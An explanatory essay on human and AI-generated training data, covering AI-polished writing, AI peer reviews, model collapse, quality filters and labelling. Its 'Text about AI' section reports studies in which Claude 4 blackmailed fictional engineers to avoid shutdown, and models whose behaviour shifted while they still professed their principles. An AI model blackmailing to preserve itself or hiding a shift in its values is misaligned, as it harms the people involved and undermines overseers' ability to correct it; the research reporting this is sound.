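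The study by Abdulhai and colleagues is strong evidence that AI polishing replaces the writer's words, but weaker evidence that it usually replaces the writer's opinion. They measured changes in meaning mainly by converting each essay to a vector and calculating how far the vector moved, and these vectors also reflect style. Although some of the expert's comments asked for changes of content, the comments are unlikely to explain the shifts, because the models changed the essays more without them.

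### Ratings that a model supplied

Peer reviews of scientific papers contain both a text and a score, so they can show what happens when people delegate a judgement to AI. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but an analysis of the 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting classed 21% as AI-generated.

Abdulhai and colleagues studied about 9,000 papers that had each received at least one AI-generated review and one human review. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. Their abstract reports a gap of a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3. The AI-generated reviews were also much more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the research, and less likely to comment on the clarity of the writing.

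Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences in the papers cannot explain the gap. Differences between reviewers might, if the people who have a model write their reviews are also more lenient. Some reviewers may also have chosen the score themselves and asked a model only to write the comments.

An AI's answer can influence a rater's judgement even when the rater did not ask for it. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those in which it matched. A dataset that kept only the final answers would record all of them as human judgements.

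If raters copy a chatbot's verdicts, a reward model trained on their preference data could learn the chatbot's preferences. For example, models tend to favour product descriptions written by a model, while people do not. Data labelled as human feedback could then pass this preference on to the next model.

#### How much text is AI-generated?

Any estimate of the share of AI text depends on the errors of the detector. If a detector catches a share d of AI texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and the true share of AI text is s, then

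share flagged = s·d + (1 − s)·f.

The detector, Pangram, flagged 21% of ICLR reviews as AI-generated. If it catches 90% of AI-generated reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human reviews, the true share is about 22%. If it instead wrongly flags 10% of human reviews, the true share is about 14%, and people wrote about four in ten of the flagged reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues say Pangram has a low false-positive rate but acknowledge that it can make mistakes.

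The figure is a poor guide to the web as a whole, since people who review machine learning papers probably use chatbots more than most. A detector's error rates may also differ for shop pages and forum posts. The figure also leaves out intermediate cases, and the same analysis found that AI had edited or written part of the text in a further 39% of the conference's papers.

### People who know that a model is learning from them

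People may also write, choose or rate differently because they know an AI system will learn from the result. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often turn down low offers, apparently to punish unfairness.

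In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 213 people, each of whom responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would play against in a later session. These participants rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the other 103 did (p = 0.01), but the two groups treated offers of $4 or more in the same way.

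The trainers might have been acting selfishly, since a fairer AI would make them better offers in the later session. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told some participants that only other people would face the AI. These participants also rejected more unfair offers.

This fairness cost participants little money. In the first experiment, they received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. The trainers also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that the AI was learning from them. Feeling watched could have changed their choices even if they didn't want to teach the AI anything.

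*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, participants kept rejecting unfair offers even after learning that their choices no longer trained an AI. Kool doubts that they necessarily felt obliged to make AI more ethical. The task may simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject such offers, and they may not have thought about the consequences.

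If the trainers did mean to teach fairness, their choices are deliberate but do not represent how they usually behave. Suppose that people normally accept $3 in 85% of cases and $4 in 95%. An AI that wants to maximise its own earnings will offer $3, because that earns it 0.85 × $7 = $5.95 on average, while offering $4 earns 0.95 × $6 = $5.70. If people accept $3 only 75% of the time while training the AI, that offer earns $5.25, and the AI will learn to offer $4 instead. The trainers may have wanted this, but a researcher who used the same data to predict ordinary bargaining would underestimate how often people accept $3.

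In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to write racist and sexist posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Contractors who write and rate answers for AI companies know they are training a model, whereas someone scrolling through a feed probably rarely thinks about whether their clicks will train one. If ratings and clicks point to different preferences, this may be both because the raters knew their answers would shape a model and because they thought for longer.

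### Text about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, including news, research and science fiction. A model that learns to continue such text also learns how people expect an AI to behave. If the AIs in these texts often deceive people or refuse to be shut down, a chatbot trained on them might do the same, so warnings about this behaviour could be self-fulfilling.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with sinister fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the last two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in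 those for the other.

The researchers then described situations to each base model and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often each model chose the bad one. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
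| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI may have been guessing rather than favouring bad actions. Those documents also made no difference to the second set of questions.

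Only the filtered version tests the effect of human-written text. Its results suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes a base model choose worse actions. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of others, so the filtered and unfiltered versions differed in more than how they portrayed AI. Pretraining was also too expensive to repeat with different random seeds.

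Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the bad action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. After post-training, the version trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it.

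#### Does the effect last in realistic conditions?

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, rather than like the Terminator.

For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about either good or bad AI, then trained them to reason about mathematics and code. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies trained on documents about good AI still did better, though by less. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the two kinds of document led to similar results, and on one test the copy trained on documents about bad AI behaved better. OpenAI suggests that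 any text about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to a model and so make good behaviour easier to learn later.

Anthropic found that training on text about AI can also improve a model's behaviour. In its tests, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably from science fiction. In one of these tests, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

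This evidence shows that new stories can help, but not that old ones caused the blackmail, because good examples might reduce bad behaviour whatever its origin.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the reasons given in a training text can matter more than the actions it describes. Fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation lowered the model's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and ethics lowered the rate to about 3%. Much human deliberation never appears in the finished text, but these results suggest that a model can learn from the reasoning that does. A model had written the reasoning in these examples, so no person needed to have deliberated over it.

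#### How little it takes to override the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a base model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained instead on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time.

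Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that put profit above the charter reduced how often the model followed the charter from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a test that only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

The 164 examples had an advantage over the documents because they demonstrated exactly the choice that the test measured. Another limitation is that the researchers trained only one model in most conditions. But developers' post-training data also contain accidental conflicts with such documents, so the result is a good reason not to rely on documents alone. Text about AI seems to matter most where later training leaves a choice open, though even then its effect can be incomplete. When fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other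 two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents.

Training documents can also have effects that appear only after later fine-tuning. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on descriptions of an invented character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The models showed neither trait at first. When the researchers fine-tuned them only to explain science in Ducky's style, the models also began urging users to let friendships drift. Across three such characters and two models, the untaught trait appeared in 23% to 93% of relevant answers. The same fine-tuning did not produce it in models that had not been trained on the documents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests could miss such an effect if it appeared only after a user fine-tuned the model.

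### When models learn from models

The boundary between human and AI text matters most when each generation of models learns from the output of the last. Rare words, opinions and styles can then disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's texts contain an unusual argument, and its successor learns from 100 texts picked at random from that model's output. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the argument (0.99¹⁰⁰). If that happens and the successor learns from nothing else, the argument is permanently lost.

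Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the mathematics for a simple case in which the data are numbers and each model learns only their mean and variance. If each new model is trained only on n numbers generated by the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. With n = 100, it typically falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500.

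The outcome is very different if the new numbers join the old ones. The average variance then levels off at a fraction

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of the original, which is about 98% for n = 100 and 84% for n = 10. The original data stay in the pool, and each new generation makes up a smaller share of it, so sampling errors stop building up. Qiao and colleagues report that training on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool, which costs less, also reduces collapse.

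Adding AI-written text to the original data, rather than replacing it, seems closer to what happens on the web, since old pages stay in archives when chatbots write new ones. But people publish the chatbot answers they like, not a random sample. Qiao and colleagues proved that if each generation keeps only the outputs closest to some ideal, the variance shrinks to zero even when the original data stay in the pool, though more slowly than when they are replaced. Their proof assumes that the ideal never changes and that no new human data arrive, so it shows a tendency and is not a forecast for the web.

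Selection could also change what models are like on average. Cadei and Internò suspect that training on conversations between people and chatbots makes each generation of models more eager to please. They combined published personality tests of 31 models released between 2019 and 2025, and found that a score for socially desirable answers rose by 0.047 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend fits their hypothesis, but developers also introduced and refined RLHF during those years, which could have produced it without any AI text in the pretraining data.

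These mathematical models treat every item as either original or synthetic, but an essay written by a student and polished by AI is a mixture of the two. The student may have supplied an unusual opinion, which helps to preserve the range of views, while the AI added the same adjectives that appear in thousands of other essays. If developers count such essays as human, they will overestimate how much variety of wording their human text adds, but discarding the essays may remove opinions that appear nowhere else. Text from before late 2022 largely avoids this problem, but it contains nothing about later events.

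## Selecting, labelling and re-collecting human data

A developer who suspects that people wrote, clicked or rated without much thought can discard the data, keep them with a label, or ask people again. For pretraining text, developers usually discard the suspect data, because a small program can sort billions of pages with little compute.

### How a quality classifier works

FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset of web pages from the AI company Hugging Face, is a good example. Its developers took four steps:

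1. They had Llama 3 score 450,000 web pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational), according to *URLs Help, Topics Guide*.
2. They trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's scores, because running Llama on every page would have cost too much. The small model has about 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens of a page, or roughly 400 words.
3. They scored every page with the small model.
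4. They kept pages that scored about 3 or more and discarded the rest.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran this classifier on 100,000 random pages from the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu was selected. The average score was 1.19, so a threshold of 3 excludes most pages. The score is one model's prediction of how another model would rate the page's educational value, and no step measures how much thought went into the page.

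Other classifiers learn to distinguish a small set of trusted texts from ordinary web pages. For DCLM, another open dataset, the trusted texts were answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and from OpenHermes, a collection of AI-generated answers. Neither source is an obvious standard for deliberate human writing.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that such a filter does not simply look for pages like the trusted ones. If a page x has probability p_T(x) in the trusted set and p_W(x) on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

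p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_W(x)).

Suppose that physics explanations make up 2% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web, while cooking advice makes up 20% of the trusted set and 10% of the web. The filter would score physics explanations 0.95 and cooking advice 0.67, even though cooking advice is ten times as common in the trusted set. It gives higher scores to pages that are unusual on the web, as well as to pages that resemble the trusted texts.

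In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, stricter filtering usually raised small models' scores on school science questions. But with most sets of trusted texts, filtering beyond a certain point made the models worse at predicting those texts. The researchers conclude that the filter helps mainly by removing bad pages.

They also report that a model trained on filtered data beat one trained on a large "high-quality" set, with 53.8% accuracy against 50.1%. But the large set was also filtered. It was the top 20% of a web crawl by classifier score, while the smaller set was the top 1% after a second round of filtering, so the experiment may show only that a stricter filter beats a looser one.

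### What the scores reward

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether the classifiers respond to style by having a language model rewrite the 100,000 pages like Wikipedia articles without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from scoring 2 or less to passing the threshold. The rewriting affected two other classifiers even more on average. Some of the rewritten pages may have been clearer, but rewriting a page this way adds no thought about whether its claims are true.

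The problem comes partly from the model that supplied the original scores. When three students rated each of 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a later version of Llama. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

An older filter was also poor at recognising reliable or carefully written text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter's trusted texts were books, Wikipedia and pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so its standard of quality depended partly on quick clicks. Across more than 17,000 news articles, scores did not differ significantly between factually reliable and unreliable outlets. Pulitzer-winning poems and plays tended to score lower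 than fan fiction. In essays from an English exam, the score was far more closely related to the topic than to the examiners' mark.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested more formally whether classifier scores measure a single quality. They argue that if the scores did, training on cleaner text should make a model better even at predicting dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling its words, but not when they ranked pages by classifier score. The test is demanding, since a model trained on textbooks could be more useful than one trained on gossip and still predict gossip badly. But the result suggests that the scores largely track style and subject.

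Filtering can also make a model look better than it is. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that DCLM's classifier put every question from two popular benchmarks in its top 5%. If some of these questions had leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% of pages would make them about 20 times as common in the training data. The model might then score higher because it had seen the answers.

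### Whose writing disappears

Gururangan and colleagues also ran the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A school's average score was 1 percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher.

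The effects add up, though. The researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county and one in an entirely rural county, if houses near the urban school cost four times as much and 60% of adults there have degrees, compared with 20% near the rural school. All their factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter is far from a simple test of wealth.

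*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) audited newer datasets for African American English. An automatic classifier found it in about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb, but in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which is drawn from FineWeb (15,907 of 1.8 billion documents). These counts are rough, because when speakers of the dialect checked texts the classifier had flagged in another dataset, fewer than half had identifiable features of the dialect.

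Deas and colleagues compared how 16 automatic filters scored web texts in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American English. Length may explain part of this difference, because some filters favour longer text, and the African American English texts averaged 510 words or tokens, compared with 785 for the others. Surprisingly, two of the other three filters used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

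Keeping more of the flagged text would not necessarily represent the dialect's speakers better. In the filtered version of C4, annotators thought that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. A developer who wants to represent the dialect's speakers would do better to work with them to find good sources than to keep more of the flagged text.

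Such exclusions can be avoided. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers adapted from English worked as well in other languages as native classifiers, and did not favour English-centred content. But scores shifted for languages absent from the classifiers' training, so a single threshold could keep very different shares of text in different languages.

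### When toxic text helps

Discarding bad text can also remove useful training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

One was steering, in which the researchers found the internal activations that best separated toxic from harmless text and shifted them away from toxicity while the model was writing. Strong steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the table pairs settings with a similar loss. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better in every column.

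| Pretraining text | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
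| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic before steering or fine-tuning, but usually less toxic afterwards than a model trained without it. The exception was heavier steering on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the two models did about equally well at a similar loss. Fine-tuning on example answers gave the 4chan model only a small advantage. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

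Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than independent directions in its activations. A concept that is rare in the data therefore ends up sharing a direction with others, so suppressing it disturbs them too. In their toy model, a rare pattern overlapped less with others as its examples became more common. In the language models, training on 4chan text made toxicity slightly easier to detect from the activations, by about one percentage point on average.

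Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of question. But Li and colleagues' own models were much smaller than commercial ones, and their best proportion of 10% may not suit larger models. They also studied toxicity rather than haste, so their results don't show whether a model needs examples of careless reasoning in order to avoid it.

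### Keeping the text and labelling it

Labelling bad text may help a model learn about it without imitating it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five training methods on three tasks, including avoiding toxic text and writing well-formatted code. Conditional training gave the best trade-off between good behaviour and ability. In this method, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, a reward model scores each sentence or line, and the developer puts a "good" marker before those above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and the developer starts each prompt with the "good" marker when using the model.

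Korbak and colleagues found that this worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, which they describe as learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. Both their method and the 4chan one keep the bad text, although the results seem to conflict. The difference is that Korbak and colleagues separate the bad text from the good during pretraining, while the 4chan method does so afterwards. In Li and colleagues' comparison, stating before each text whether it was toxic brought the ToxiGen score down to 19.0, close to the 16.3 of the 4chan model with weak steering, but the labels hardly helped on Real Toxicity Prompts.

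*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a variant that scatters a warning marker through unsafe passages. When the model generates text, the software steers it away from continuations likely to produce the marker.

A label can also name the source of a text, leaving the model to learn what that source is like. In the earlier example of forum posts and textbooks, a model given the source would not have to infer it from formal notation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* used only website names as labels, and dropped them for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 56.0% for training on data that a quality classifier had filtered further. This is a rare direct comparison of labelling with selecting, but the differences are small, each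 figure comes from one training run, and the same classifier had already filtered the data once.

Users can also put a label in the prompt to ask for a particular kind of writing. The model scored 54.7% on common-sense questions without a label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's address.

One drawback of labels is that a model can come to depend on them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, the labels helped. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found a similar pattern with real text. Training with full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only to 46.9% when it contained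 none. The researchers could not reproduce the gain from website names alone.

Quality labels did not speed up training in that study, possibly because it used FineWeb-Edu, whose developers had already removed the low-scoring pages. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later reported that quality scores speed up training if they are fine-grained enough.

Labelling loses less than discarding, because writing in a dialect stays in the data even if a classifier marks it as poor. But if the developer then always asks the model for "good" text, its answers will still rarely include that dialect. Labels for whole documents also cannot separate the health economist's careful argument from her habitual pronouns.

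### Asking people again

When the data are ratings or clicks, a developer can go back to people and ask in a way that gives them more chance to think. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items and rewording others, the latter to find answers that depend on phrasing. They also suggest varying the order of options to find people who favour whichever comes first, and asking several questions about each idea, such as helpfulness, to find people who understand it differently.

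Showing raters some items twice adds little cost, but the results are more useful for comparing types of question than for assessing individual raters. Suppose each rater judges 400 pairs of answers and sees 20 of them twice, which adds 5% to the cost. If a rater makes the same choice both times in 70% of the repeats, the standard error of that figure is about 10 percentage points, so the developer can identify only the most erratic raters. With 25 raters there are 500 repeats, and the standard error for the whole group falls to about 2 points, which is precise enough to show whether raters judge one type of question more consistently than another.

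In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer questions, read briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer again. This takes far too long to use for individual chatbot answers. One person spending a minute on each pair of answers could compare 33,000 pairs in 550 hours. If groups of 12 discussed each pair for 20 minutes, the same task would take 132,000 person-hours. Discussion is more practical for settling a few general rules, which individual human or AI judges can then apply.

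Discussion can also introduce biases, for instance if confident speakers dominate or people say what sounds respectable. A good test would be to train one reward model on the answers people gave before discussing and another on the answers they gave afterwards. Other people could then take advice from the resulting chatbots and judge them some weeks later, when they know whether the advice worked.

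#### Inferring what people want

Another approach keeps the original behaviour but changes what the algorithm tries to learn from it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this task the inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state that caused it. In one of their examples, an algorithm trained on radiologists' decisions predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, when they may be tired, but its designers want the radiologists' considered judgement.

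Working backwards requires a model of how wants lead to behaviour. Suppose that 30% of users want to see celebrity gossip and click on it 60% of the time, while the others click on it 40% of the time out of habit. The overall click rate is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46,

and someone who clicks has only a 39% chance of wanting the gossip (0.18 / 0.46). But the overall rate would also be 46% if 80% of users wanted gossip and clicked half the time, while the others clicked 30% of the time. A click would then mean an 87% chance of wanting it.

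The platform cannot tell these cases apart by collecting more clicks of the same kind. It needs other evidence, such as the small surveys that Agan and colleagues propose or an experiment that slows some people down. An algorithm that relies on the wrong model of behaviour will misjudge every user.

### Training on the best-behaved people

Most quality filters judge a text or a click. Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposes judging the people behind it as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

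1. Models trained on human behaviour reproduce it.
2. People differ in competence and moral maturity, and this shows in how they use digital devices.
3. Software can detect these differences from clicks, typing and other traces.
4. People broadly agree on which traits are desirable.
5. Enough data would remain after selection.
6. So developers should train each system on people who are "most competent, eligible, or morally versed" for its task.

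Self-driving cars would learn from experienced, calm drivers, and shopping sites from customers who care about health and the environment. Social media feeds would learn from slow, considered interactions instead of impulsive ones.

The first premise is limited, as described earlier, because ranking and post-training can change what a system learns. The fifth is plausible for platforms with billions of clicks, but less so for specialised text. The second and third are weaker than they look, because a link between a trait and good behaviour across a group is poor evidence about an individual. Suppose that 10% of men and 5% of women drive dangerously. Discarding all the men's data would remove the data of nine safe men for every dangerous one and still leave the dangerous women's data. The car already records braking and following distance, so a developer can select safe driving without guessing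 anyone's sex or personality.

Hagendorff answers worries about accuracy by arguing that errors matter only if there are a great many of them, because the data are aggregated. That is true of random errors, but aggregation does not remove errors that mostly affect particular groups, like those made by the filters that Gururangan and Deas studied.

#### Who decides?

Hagendorff says that hardly anyone disputes the value of traits such as rationality, openness and impulse control. He also lists extraversion, but many introverts would dispute its value. His support for giving less weight to users at the political extremes is more troublesome, because in the 1840s such a rule would have given less weight to many American abolitionists.

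His case for considered behaviour is also hard to reconcile with his case for agreement. He cites Haidt's work to argue that moral intuitions are usually an adequate guide for choosing data, yet he wants feeds to learn from slow thinking because quick reactions are prone to bias. He needs to explain why quick intuitions are good enough for the people choosing the data but not for the people supplying it.

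Hagendorff answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that developers already build values into their products without users' consent, and that it is better to choose those values openly. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) add in *Why we need biased AI* that neutrality is itself contestable. They are right that using all the data is not neutral, since it gives the most weight to whoever posts or clicks most. But this only shows that someone has to choose. Publishing the selection criteria lets people object to them but gives those people no part in the decision.

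#### Whose voice disappears?

Hagendorff accepts that his method would put some people at a disadvantage, including those with little education or "bad language". He compares this to hiring firefighters, where a strength test favours men but the job requires strength. The comparison works for driving, which requires safe habits, but not for language, because people can give sound advice in slang and a chatbot has to understand slang. Hagendorff also notes that social position is largely inherited and can reflect injustice, so his filter would partly favour people who were lucky.

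The method also requires detailed tracking of people's personalities, health and beliefs. Hagendorff concedes that this damages privacy. He argues in defence that companies already collect such data, but calls this "a weak excuse".

#### What must a model know of bad behaviour?

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model with no experience of bad behaviour may be harder to control. How much this matters depends on the task. Videos recorded by careful drivers still show reckless drivers on the road, so a car trained on them can learn to expect reckless driving. But careful drivers rarely skid or drift out of their lane, so the car may not learn how to recover when it does. Careless drivers' recordings contain more skids and drifts. A developer could use these recordings to teach the car to recognise danger, but have it imitate only the safe recoveries.
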